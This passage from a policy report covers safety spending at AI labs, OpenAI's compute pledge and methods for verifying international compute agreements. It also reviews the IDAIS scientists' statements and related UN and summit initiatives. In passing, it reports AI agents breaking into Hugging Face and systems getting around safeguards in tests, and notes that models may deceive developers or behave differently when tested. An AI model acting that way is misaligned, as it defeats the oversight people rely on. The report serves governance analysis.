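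Counting individual companies' publications also has problems. Finke, in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, had a language model classify 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind from their titles. By this count, safety's share of publications was rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic up to 2025. But readers pointed out that Finke had missed a separate website where Anthropic publishes alignment research. They also noted that companies keep most of their work on frontier models' capabilities secret, which makes safety's share of their research look larger than it is.

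Staff numbers are more recent. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimated that the people working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of that column, Olson counted about 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 per cent. The summary criticises the count for leaving "safety" undefined. The employee total presumably includes salespeople and lawyers, so the share among researchers could be higher.

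The best figure comes from Anthropic, which estimated that safety work took about 6 per cent of its R&D computing power in a single week, 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes such figures as a way for the public to follow what AI laboratories do, and plans to let outside evaluators monitor its own figures. To reach one third without taking computing power from its other research, Anthropic would need about 41 per cent more computing power in total, and nearly eight times as much for safety.

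The AI laws in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois set no minimum for safety spending, so developers decide what share of their research budgets goes to safety.

### OpenAI's promise of 20 per cent

OpenAI had promised a fixed share before any of the five documents appeared. Its *Introducing Superalignment*, published on 5 July 2023, pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much more intelligent than people. The company set up a team under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike. The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run it on vast amounts of computing power, so it would need chips more than anything else.

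The words "to date" limited OpenAI's promise to a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. If its computing power doubled every year, the promised amount would be only 2.5 per cent of the total by July 2026.

About six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, 2024) that the team never came close to getting even that much, and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between quarterly budget rounds. One said nobody had explained how to calculate the 20 per cent. It could have meant 5 per cent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 per cent a year for three years and the rest in the fourth.

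In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI, and the company disbanded their team of about 25 people. Kahn's sources were anonymous, but Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

That summer, US senators wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it would honour the promise (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). OpenAI replied that it would. Its head, Sam Altman, wrote on 1 August that the 20 per cent was for safety efforts "across the entire company", NDTV reported.

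Altman's wording describes a broader purpose than the original promise. In 2023 OpenAI expected many teams to contribute to aligning superintelligence, and it described its work on the safety of current models as additional. Under Altman's wording, that work could also count. The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI can still say it is keeping its promise, but outsiders could check this only if the company published its figures.

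### Relabelling and the shortage of researchers

Any developer that has to reach one third could classify more of its work as safety, as Altman's wording allows. This would be more tempting under a legal minimum, because relabelling is nearly free, while the developer in the example would have to find at least $2.7 billion a year to really comply.

Regulators could limit how much product development companies relabel as safety research by fixing a list of eligible research areas and excluding work that mainly improves the product. The definition may matter more than the percentage, because ten per cent under a strict definition could easily pay for more safety research than a third under a loose one that lets in a lot of ordinary product development. A strict definition would, however, leave out some valuable safety research.

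A spending target could still be useful if developers have to prove that their systems are safe. A company that cannot release a model without a good safety case will pay for the research it needs, but that research can take years. The company also has little reason to fund results that help its competitors just as much, especially if it shares them widely, as the Oxford signers wanted. Bengio and colleagues add that if safety remains too difficult, governments will need extreme measures to stop developers from cutting corners.

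The shortage of researchers is harder to overcome. If 373 people work on safety at the four companies, reaching a third of the workforce would mean increasing their number tenfold, to about 3,700. Nobody can train that many specialists in a year or two, and companies that hired hastily would get worse research for their money.

Supporters of the target can reply that researchers can change fields. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that machine-learning experts who had never worked on alignment would be critical to solving it. Money also buys computing power, and according to Kahn, a lack of computing power had held back the more ambitious ideas of Leike's team. AI systems now do some of the research too, so a safety team can use many more chips without hiring in proportion. At Anthropic, AI-driven work used about 12 per cent of R&D computing power in the same week of July 2026. People still have to check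 the results, especially when the AI system researching deception may deceive its developers.

Judging by these replies, a steady increase looks feasible, but a jump from 3 per cent to 33 does not. The Venice signers allowed for a steady increase more clearly, because they wanted their funds to "scale to" a significant fraction, while the Oxford signers proposed a fixed minimum.

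## Verification and international institutions

The Venice signers wanted the global research funds they proposed to pay for verification as well as safety. Verification methods let a government check whether a developer's or another state's claims about AI are true. Registers, red lines and safety cases all take money and time, and a government will hesitate to adopt them if a rival can promise to do the same and secretly break that promise.

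The version of the statement that Noema printed after the Venice meeting gave the funds a target of one third of AI research and development, the share that the Oxford and Beijing signers had demanded of developers. The official version has "a significant fraction" instead. Several other sentences also differ, so Noema probably printed a late draft from which the figure was later removed.

### From market access to a world body

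The IDAIS signers in Beijing proposed to enforce common standards through trade. International auditors would examine each country's AI rules, and only countries whose rules met the global standard would have access to global markets. A country with excellent laws but no inspectors might therefore pass. Losing access would hurt a country whose companies sell AI abroad, but would do little to stop a government from building a dangerous system for its own use. The signers did not specify who would appoint the auditors, or whether a country that failed the audit would lose access for only its AI products or for all its goods.

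Six months later, the IDAIS signers in Venice focused on institutions and kept market access only as an example of a penalty. They proposed that each state set up an authority to detect and respond to domestic AI incidents. An international body would bring these authorities together and ensure that every state adopted a minimum set of measures, including registration, disclosure and tripwires. Over time, the body could set standards for verification methods and commit to using them. The signers saw it as a first step towards the stricter international regime they wanted in the long term.

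National rules could still differ, but the signers asked states to keep their safety frameworks comparable and to recognise each other's. If Britain accepted a safety case that Japanese experts had approved, the developer would not have to write another. Developers might then take their models to whichever country approves them most easily. The Beijing signers proposed an audit of national rules, which would help to prevent that.

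A tripwire is a condition that triggers a response agreed in advance. The signers gave no examples, but one could be based on the hardest British test network. Governments might agree that when a model takes over this network without help, the developer's government must warn the others within a day and restrict access to the model until operators of critical systems have had time to prepare. OpenAI's two Astra models would have met this condition. The company's own risk rating would be a worse trigger, because the company would lose sales by raising it.

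The signers also wanted a global contingency plan for severe incidents but did not draft one. It would have to name a contact in every country, specify who can order a cloud company to stop a customer's jobs, and keep hospitals and power grids running if they depend on the affected AI system. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 entered one company's systems. If they had spread to servers in ten countries, officials would have needed such a plan within hours.

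States could start on some of this before they can verify much. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) rated several kinds of agreement by how well states could verify them, in *Verification for International AI Governance*. (Trager signed the last three IDAIS statements.) They think states could already verify an agreement to share knowledge of AI risks, within political limits. They do not think states can yet verify an agreement to detect and respond to emergencies in computing, and are unsure whether five years of serious effort would be enough. Contact lists and joint exercises are still useful, because a country benefits from its own preparations even if others do not do all they promised.

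The Shanghai signers wanted an international body to coordinate standards and verification for their red lines on behaviour, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*. This requires more access than the earlier designs because inspectors need evidence from everyday use in every country where the system runs, whereas they can check a limit on training with records of a few very large training runs.

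### Audits, software and hardware

The Venice signers expected comprehensive verification to combine independent audits, software such as audit trails, and hardware mechanisms on AI chips.

Inspectors can count chips, read records and question staff. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says that inspectors with access to data centres could start immediately, by counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure that none leave. But inspectors can't tell what a chip is calculating by looking at it. Employees may know, and they may also know of sites that their government has not declared. However, a state can keep the number of people involved in a violation small, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that whistleblower programmes depend on that number and on how loyal those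 people are.

An audit trail is a log of what a computer system did. For a data centre, it would list each job with its model, code, data, chips and duration. Dong also wants a record of the tools an AI system used and the actions it took, which would help with the Shanghai red lines. Each entry can include a short code calculated from the entry before it, so that altering one entry makes all the following codes wrong. Correct codes show that nobody rewrote the log, but not that the entries were true to begin with or that every job is in it.

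Hardware can provide evidence that does not depend on the operator's honesty. A chip could count its own operations, or prove roughly where it is by how quickly it answers distant servers. Nvidia's widely used H100 chip already has counters for operations and power, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and an operator could tamper with them through the chip's built-in software (Ansari, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). Inspectors can also attach devices outside the chip, such as power meters or network taps that copy the data passing between chips. These devices work with existing chips but measure the computation less directly.

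### Checking a model without seeing it

Developers will not show a foreign inspector their weights, and states will not show their military data. Harack and colleagues describe a way around this using cryptographic commitments. A commitment is a short string calculated from a file. Nobody can work out the file from the string, and finding a different file that gives the same string is practically impossible.

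The procedure has four steps:

1. While a model trains, equipment in the data centre calculates commitments for its code, data and weights, and the developer gives these strings to the inspector.
2. Later, the developer brings the actual files to a neutral data centre, which both sides have built and guard together.
3. Computers there recalculate the strings. If they match, the files are the ones from the training run.
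4. The inspector's tests run on the files inside the neutral centre, and only the results leave it.

The inspector can keep the tests secret too, so the developer cannot prepare a model to pass them.

The procedure fails if the developer can calculate commitments for harmless files while training on others. The commitments therefore have to come from equipment that both sides have checked. Some newer chips have suitable security features, known as confidential computing. Another option is a device on the network cables. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a schematic design for a gateway that captures a cluster's traffic for later checking, without requiring a processor that both sides trust. The captured traffic is raw evidence, and inspectors still need other methods to decide whether the work broke a rule.

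The neutral centre would be a prime target for spies because it would briefly hold both sides' most valuable models. Scher and Thiergart suggest a cruder check that avoids this problem. Inspectors could divide a site into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry answers to customers but not the data that chips must exchange in a large training run. Inspectors would only have to check the cables and would not need to see the code.

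### One site with 100,000 chips

Suppose a state declares a data centre with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. It reports one training run that lasted 90 days (7.8 million seconds) and used 40 per cent of the chips' full speed. The total is

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations,

or about three times the threshold in California and New York. To confirm it, an inspector would have to check every factor in the calculation, and also what the chips were working on.

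| Claim | How to check it | How to defeat the check |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 chips | Count them, record serial numbers, install cameras | Keep more chips somewhere else |
| 10¹⁵ operations a second | Test a sample of chips | Calculate with fewer digits, which often doubles the speed |
| 40 per cent utilisation | Power meters, chip counters, network taps | Run the chips harder than declared |
| 90 days | Continuous power and network records | Start before the meters are in place |
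| One training run | Rerun samples of the logged work | Give a secret run a harmless label |

The site would be hard to miss. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the power draw of 10,000 H100 chips at about 10 megawatts, so 100,000 of them would draw roughly 100 megawatts. But the site could perform 7.8 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days at full speed, so if the real utilisation was 53 per cent instead of 40, the state had about 10²⁶ operations left over for a secret model. Power meters alone could not show whether it had trained one, because they cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulations.

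The state could also declare the full amount of computing but mislabel a third of it, for instance as work for customers. An inspector can detect this by rerunning randomly chosen log entries. If a third of the entries are false, the chance that ten reruns miss every false one is (2/3)¹⁰, or less than 2 per cent. If only one entry in 100 is false, the inspector needs about 300 reruns to be 95 per cent confident of finding a false one, but the mislabelled work then amounts to only 3 × 10²⁴ operations, far below the threshold.

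A careful cheat would overstate the chips used for real jobs rather than invent fake ones. It could serve customers with 20,000 chips, log the work as having used 52,000, and use the other 32,000 for the secret run. An inspector who reran the work would get matching results, and would notice the fraud only by knowing how many chips the work should have needed. Baker and colleagues list this kind of estimate as an open research problem, along with detecting code and data designed to fool a rerun.

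None of these checks would reveal chips at another site. With the same chips and utilisation, a hidden site would need about 32,000 chips to complete 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, but only 8,000 in a year. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably find data centres above about 10,000 H100s and may miss smaller ones. A state willing to take a year could therefore stay just below that size. If algorithms keep improving at the rate in the Science paper, about 500 chips would be enough for the same result three years later, and they would fit in an ordinary building.

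Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as dangerous models come to need less computing power, the search for hidden chips is the first part of verification to fail. They cite Epoch AI's attempt to map the world's frontier AI chips from public sources. Of 20.2 million chips, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them but located the sites housing only 15 per cent, though it was looking only for large sites. Intelligence agencies could surely find more.

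New chips are much easier to track because few companies can make them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, they would have to search only for chips that already existed when the agreement began, a stock that grows every year without tracking.

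### How ready the methods are

| Method | Estimate | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections, interviews, whistleblower programmes | Available now, according to Scher and Thiergart and Baker and colleagues | States must allow access, and accomplices may keep quiet |
| Devices outside the chip | Perhaps several months to design, build and install, according to Harack and colleagues | Unproven against a determined state |
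| Secure processor added to existing chips | Under two years to design and test one version, according to Scher and Thiergart | Needs an enclosure that resists tampering |
| New meters built into chips | 18 months to 4 years of development, then 4 years to spread, according to Ansari | Needs the chipmakers, and does not cover older chips |

Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those most useful for a treaty are the least mature. The mechanisms would need little extra hardware. One design puts 10,000 small security blocks of up to 40,000 transistors each on a chip, which is about half a per cent of the transistors on an H100. Another design sends everything that enters or leaves the chip through a guard processor, and the published research does not establish how much this would slow the chip down. The greatest drawback is probably the wait, since Ansari's figures add up to between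 five and a half and eight years.

Harack and colleagues are more optimistic and think states could verify rules for data centres within a few years. Much of the difference comes from their reliance on devices outside the chip. Their estimate of "several months" also covers only making and installing such devices, not finding out whether they work against an adversary. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around both kinds of hardware until research advances substantially. Software that recognises AI training from power use and network traffic has the same weakness. It has reached 95 per cent accuracy with cooperative users, according to Ansari, but researchers have not systematically tested it on users who disguise their work.

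Such tests have begun on a small scale. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (2026) describes two projects. Amodo, a hardware company, is building a pilot that taps the network of one rack of Nvidia H200 chips and recomputes their work. Moving from one rack to 100,000 chips will be a big step. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a cluster of H100 servers that a government-funded team tries to cheat. The team publishes its results even when a method fails. The companies are describing their own work, but the second project is the kind of stress test that the Venice signers asked for.

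*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, a June 2026 paper on how to check limits on AI research itself, warns that it and similar work could serve as a guide for people trying to evade those limits.

### Nuclear and chemical inspection

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks states' declarations of nuclear material against what its inspectors find, and uses seals and cameras to detect tampering between visits. Ansari recommends the same standard for AI chips, under which a seal may be breakable as long as nobody can break it unnoticed. Baker and colleagues would also borrow the principle that a state that refuses an inspection is suspected of a violation.

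Better verification methods can also make new treaties possible. Harack and colleagues cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which became feasible partly because the two sides had found new ways to verify missiles. Advanced chipmaking, like uranium enrichment, requires rare equipment, so controlling a few factories and suppliers gives substantial control over production.

Chemical weapons control is a better comparison for a technology that private companies use every day. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention visit ordinary factories, and a company may cover equipment or restrict access to protect its trade secrets if it can show compliance in another way. Members can also demand an inspection of any suspicious site at short notice. Six of the eight plans for AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include such inspections. But no member of the convention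 demanded one in its first 25 years. Publicly accusing another country can harm a government's other dealings with it.

The comparison with nuclear inspection fails because computing leaves less evidence. Enriching uranium leaves particles that inspectors can collect from a wall years later, whereas a chip keeps no trace of a finished calculation unless something recorded it. The computing needed for a given AI capability also falls every year, while the uranium needed for a bomb stays about the same. A state could also respect every limit on chips and still steal a trained model's weights on a hard drive. Dong adds that AI models are opaque, change quickly and may behave differently when they recognise a test, so no single certificate can be enough.

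Limits on cyberattacks are especially hard to verify. Harack and colleagues think robust agreements against making cyberweapons are infeasible, because states can develop and store the weapons in secret. The Beijing red line on cyberattacks is easier to verify than such an agreement, at least for models that need a large data centre, but verification will become harder as smaller models acquire the same skills.

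### Objections from both capitals

Dong thinks the United States and China do not have to trust each other before they can inspect each other, though many people assume they do. Cold War negotiators used seismic monitoring, satellites and inspections because they did not trust the other side. This is convincing up to a point, but both governments would still have to trust the equipment. Harack and colleagues write that nobody can check the entire structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. The two countries could therefore hardly rely on meters inside each other's chips. Simple external devices are more promising because the two countries could build them together in older factories.

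Some hardware could also enforce rules, for example by stopping a chip that has no valid licence. Whoever issues the licences could then switch off another country's AI. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action. That reduces the danger of abuse, but it would let a violator's ally block the action.

States may reasonably worry that inspections would enable espionage, since a data centre may hold military and commercial secrets. Harack and colleagues advise states to keep AI sites away from sensitive military equipment, and to consider leaving routine checks to software and using human inspectors only for unclear cases. States that build their AI sites inside military bases now will find inspections much harder to accept later.

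American export controls, which limit China's access to advanced chips, make verification easier in one respect. Scher and Thiergart note that fewer governments have to take part if fewer of them hold many chips. But the controls also give Chinese buyers a reason to hide what they have, because declaring a smuggled chip means admitting to a crime. A treaty would probably have to offer an amnesty for chips that owners declare at the start. As a further incentive, Baker and colleagues suggest that sellers could replace bans on whole countries with checks on how customers use the chips. China would then gain something by letting inspectors in.

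Making market access conditional invites accusations of protectionism. Dong writes that terms such as "safety case" and "frontier threshold" have become tools of American industrial policy that shield some firms and make export controls look respectable. If American companies and institutes write the global standard, the Beijing proposal would turn this complaint into a trade dispute. Joint standards, tests that anyone qualified can repeat, and a right of appeal would help. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a successful precedent, since its members agreed to restrict trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries that did not join.

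The large economies supported the Protocol, though. Most frontier developers are in the United States and China, whose markets few countries could do without. The penalty would therefore work better against smaller states than against these two, which matter most.

### Institutions in late 2026

No international body can inspect a data centre or compel a state to declare its chips. Several carry out parts of the Venice design:

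| Venice proposal | Closest institution | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Body of national safety authorities | International Network of AI Safety Institutes | China was not a founding member; no power over members |
| Scientific agreement on risks | UN scientific panel on AI | No recommendations; no military AI |
| Forum for all states | UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | American support; binding decisions |
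| International governance regime | World AI Cooperation Organization | The United States and the EU; no known inspection role |

The General Assembly appointed the UN panel's 40 members early in 2026. The panel's reports cover the opportunities, risks and effects of civilian AI, and may inform policy but not prescribe it, according to Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*. The Global Dialogue began in September 2025. The United States did not attend the launch. The day before, it had argued that global governance and centralised control would stifle innovation and help authoritarian governments. The UN's Scientific Advisory Board has issued a brief on verifying frontier AI without exposing confidential information, according to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*.

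The summits that began at Bletchley Park have also moved away from safety. Bruun and colleagues report that 62 states, including China, signed the declaration of the Paris summit in February 2025, but the United States and Britain did not. The declaration's six priorities include jobs, sustainability and access to AI, and safety appears only in a list of desirable qualities.

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. Concordia AI reported at the time that it aimed to promote cooperation on innovation, close the gap between rich and poor countries, and coordinate governance. A year later, the chair of the World AI Conference in Shanghai backed the organisation's founding agreement, according to MLex's *China AI summit chair's statement backs global AI cooperation* (2026), which calls it the first intergovernmental AI body. Lingua Sinica lists 29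 founding members, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa. In a 2025 speech that MIRI quotes, Li asked for a global framework with "broad consensus". The organisation cannot yet provide that because it does not include the United States or any EU country.

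## Influence on governments and later statements

Several of these institutions resemble what the scientists asked for, but the resemblance alone doesn't show that the statements led to them. Governments also read company policies, think-tank papers and the news, and many of the proposals were circulating before the first dialogue.

Four kinds of evidence would be more convincing. An official document could cite a statement, or an official could testify that it affected a decision. A law or declaration could repeat a statement's distinctive wording, as CnAISDA's launch document repeated phrases from the Venice text. A government could also change course soon after hearing from the signers, when nothing else explains the change. Testimony would be the strongest, but there is hardly any outside China.

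The organisers wanted to influence governments from the start. One stated purpose of the Oxford meeting was to "inform intergovernmental processes" (*Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety*). After Venice, Ya-Qin Zhang claimed that many governments, including China's, had used the statements as a "critical and credible source of references" for their policies (*Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*). He did not name any other government or a particular rule. He is a convener of the dialogues, so he has an interest in the claim, though he may also know of private uses.

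### The AI summits

The Oxford statement came out the day before the Bletchley summit, which left almost no time to change a declaration that governments negotiate in advance. The wording doesn't suggest borrowing either. In the declaration, as quoted by Computer Weekly, governments called the risks of AI "inherently international in nature" and promised to cooperate on AI that "supports the good of all". The Oxford statement, as published by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, calls AI safety "a global public good" that deserves public and private investment. The sentiments are similar, but the declaration contains none of the statement's proposals for a register, red lines or a spending share. Any influence at Bletchley more likely came from the signers who attended.

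The timing fits better for the Seoul summit, which followed the Beijing statement by two months. Companies at the summit promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". That condition makes the promise closer to some companies' own safety policies than to a Beijing red line.

In one case, a government statement influenced the scientists. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) set out governments' plans for an international network to advance the science of AI safety. Four months later, the Venice signers welcomed the new safety institutes and proposed a stronger body to bring national authorities together.

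Governments gave safety so little space at the 2025 Paris summit that they had hardly any occasion to draw on the scientists' statements. The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a public appeal launched later that year, hoped that states would endorse a first set of red lines at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. Their later progress report mentions only a workshop they held during that summit.

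### The United Nations

The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, cites both the Oxford and the Beijing statements in two notes in its 2025 report on AI governance, a broad survey (ITU). The notes show that UN staff knew of the statements, but not that anybody acted on them.

The signers have had more visible influence than their statements. Bengio co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, and on 23 September 2026 he briefed the Security Council. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), he asked for a common definition of AI incidents, a shared system for reporting them, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. These requests closely match the Venice and Shanghai statements. But he is among the most cited scientists in the world, so governments would probably have asked for his advice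 even without the dialogues.

The heads of two AI companies made related proposals at the same meeting. Sam Altman of OpenAI said companies shouldn't build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe, which is close to the burden of proof the scientists wanted. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted states to have ways to evaluate frontier models.

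This was the Council's first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). In that year's General Assembly debate, 128 of 194 speakers mentioned AI, up from five speakers four years earlier. Because attention to AI was growing so quickly, and ChatGPT alone would explain much of the increase, the timing is weak evidence of influence.

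The closest match with the scientists' proposals outside China comes from a group of national leaders. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) first appeared on 21 September with signatures from leaders or ministers of 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, and from the president of the European Commission. They made three requests:

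- companies should accept mandatory testing before release, and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks;
- governments should coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents;
- UN members should explore an institution that can set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

The Venice signers had asked for most of this two years earlier. However, the leaders did not mention the dialogues or use any of the more distinctive terms, such as "safety case", "tripwire" or "red line". They justified the call by saying that AI systems had recently got around safeguards in tests and broken into real systems. Those incidents probably prompted the call, though the statements may have helped make the remedies familiar.

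According to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026), most of the main AI powers had not signed the call by the next day, including the United States, China, Britain, Japan and India. Britain's prime minister said, however, that he wanted to broker a global agreement himself.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The Global Call came out in September 2025, two months after the Shanghai dialogue. It asked governments to agree on international red lines, "with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. By mid-2026, more than 300 prominent people, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, and over 90 organisations had signed it.

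At least twelve of the individuals who signed the Call had also signed an IDAIS statement, among them Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi. People who build or regulate frontier models also signed the Call, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Anthropic's head of information security; Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53; and Brando Benifei, who helped to steer the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament. Zhipu signed as a company under its international name, Z.ai, whereas only individuals sign the IDAIS statements.

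The organisers cite the Beijing statement as a precedent, and three of their examples of possible red lines resemble Beijing ones:

| Subject | Beijing statement | Example in the Global Call |
|---|---|---|
| Replication and improvement | None without human "approval and assistance" | None without "explicit human authorization" |
| Weapons | No substantial help with weapons of mass destruction, and no violation of the weapons conventions | No release of systems that help to develop such weapons or "violate" the conventions |
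| Cyberattacks | No system able to cause serious losses on its own | No "uncontrolled release" of systems able to disrupt critical infrastructure |

The replication example settles an ambiguity in the Beijing text by making authorisation alone sufficient. The weapons example repeats the odd idea that an AI system could violate a treaty, which is good evidence of borrowing because two groups are unlikely to make that slip independently. The cyberattack example is much easier for companies to accept because it allows a controlled release.

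Power seeking and deception are missing from the examples. The organisers added bans on some human uses of AI, such as mass surveillance and letting AI decide on a nuclear launch. They also say the campaign doesn't endorse any particular red line. The signers therefore agreed that there should be red lines but not on what those lines should be, which is less than the 24 people in Beijing had agreed on.

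The end-of-2026 deadline will almost certainly pass without an agreement. The organisers' own plan was more modest than their public demand, as they hoped that by the end of the year either the General Assembly would pass a resolution inviting negotiations or willing ministers would launch them in a statement. The September leaders' call comes closest to these outcomes, but the leaders only wanted to "explore" a new institution and did not launch negotiations on red lines.

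UN officials have continued to press for an agreement. On 7 September the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, asked governments for common red lines and independent verification, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’ as nations compete* (2026). In late November, Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). His deadline is almost eleven months later than the Call's.

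The organisers give a more favourable account of their progress, reporting contact with diplomats from over twenty countries and six workshops in six months, including the 2025 Athens Roundtable, held in London. They also say the same six areas of risk, including loss of control, cyberattacks and children's safety, came up "independently" at every workshop. "Independently" is too strong, because the workshops belonged to one campaign, which had already published examples of red lines.

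The organisers also name Pope Francis and US Vice President JD Vance among leaders who have voiced support for binding international guardrails. Francis died five months before the Call came out. In September 2026, the White House science adviser told the Security Council that the American government's position was that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

### The Singapore Consensus

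Singapore's government convened researchers in April 2025 and May 2026 to discuss a less divisive subject, research priorities for AI safety. Participants agreed on which problems are most important, but not on what governments should require of developers. The document from the first meeting grouped the problems into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release.

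The second, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), covers the following year's developments, including more capable AI agents and growing misuse. According to its executive summary, safety incidents were by then affecting millions of users.

The organisers wanted to encourage public and private investment so that safety research keeps pace with AI capabilities. The one-third demand was based on the same reasoning, but the Singapore text does not specify a share of spending. A spending target would need a list of eligible research, and the Singapore priorities, which researchers from many countries have already agreed on, could serve as that list.

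Research priorities are easier to agree on than red lines because they don't require anyone to give anything up. A company can support research into detecting deception while still selling a model that might deceive. But if the research succeeds, regulators will be able to enforce rules they can't enforce now.

### The London statement

The fifth IDAIS dialogue took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. The Safe AI Forum organised it with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which Robert Trager directs. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026) reprints the dialogue's statement in English and Chinese. The statement is more than twice as long as the Oxford one and much more practical.

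| Subject | Earlier IDAIS statements | London |
|---|---|---|
| Main danger | Loss of control and misuse | Misuse by criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors |
| Evidence before release | Developers demonstrate safety | Tests above a capability threshold, with delayed release where necessary |
| What governments need | Registers of models (Oxford, Beijing, Venice) | Their own capacity to test models |
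| Red lines | A request to define them, a list of five, or a call for verifiable ones | None |
| Safety research | One third of budgets (Oxford, Beijing); "a significant fraction" (Venice) | Government funding, with no amount |
| Open models | Registration of copies and derivatives (Oxford) | Delayed release; removal of dangerous biological knowledge from training data |
| Loss of control | A central concern, with observed cases by Shanghai | One of the "broader set of risks ahead" |

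Taken together, the London proposals on cyberattacks would have governments and developers first agree on a level of hacking ability that triggers testing. If a model reached that level, the developer would delay its general release and give trusted defenders early access so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. After the general release, customers who wanted the strongest abilities would have to prove their identity. Delay matters most for open models, because a developer can't recall them once they are released.

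The signers wanted a "legal compact" to set these thresholds and delays because they did not want to rely on voluntary commitments alone. Five months later, after a meeting at the White House, American technology companies instead signed a "morally binding" accord to police themselves, according to Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026).

To prevent biological attacks, the signers wanted mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar molecules. A company that makes DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of known pathogens and check who the customer is. Screening works whichever AI model the customer used, including open models with no safeguards. It has to be international because a buyer refused in one country could otherwise order from another. However, the signers also warn that AI may design pathogens unlike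 any known one, and a simple comparison could miss those.

They also wanted tiered oversight, like the safety levels for biological laboratories. Authorities would get early access to the models most likely to help with dangerous biology, so that "consequential judgements are not left to developers alone". This returns some of the responsibility to governments, despite the doubts in the Science paper about how fast they could build the expertise.

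The London signers were also less hopeful than those of the earlier statements. They wrote that some damage from cyberattacks was "now likely" and that urgent action could keep it from affecting society as a whole.

As with the Oxford statement, the two language versions differ. In English, the signers wrote that "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" are at stake. The official Chinese translation instead refers to hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. The Chinese footnote also defines non-state actors as those without government authorisation, which leaves out private hackers working for a state. The English definition has no such exception.

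### Why the subject changed

Recent events explain part of the change. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* reports that on 7 April, ten days before the meeting, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws. The London signers probably had this model in mind when they wrote that AI could now break into "every major operating system and browser". The organisers had probably chosen the subject before the news, since they could hardly have arranged an international meeting in ten days, but the news may have made the text more urgent.

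Politics is another plausible explanation, and the text supports it. The signers called these attacks a "common threat" and said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate. Criminals can harm both countries, and each can protect its power grid or screen DNA orders without letting the other inspect its data centres. The two governments later made a similarly limited agreement. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that in September they decided to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November.

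The signers may also have dropped demands, especially the one-third share, because governments had ignored them, but neither the statement nor Tsinghua University's account of the meeting gives this reason.

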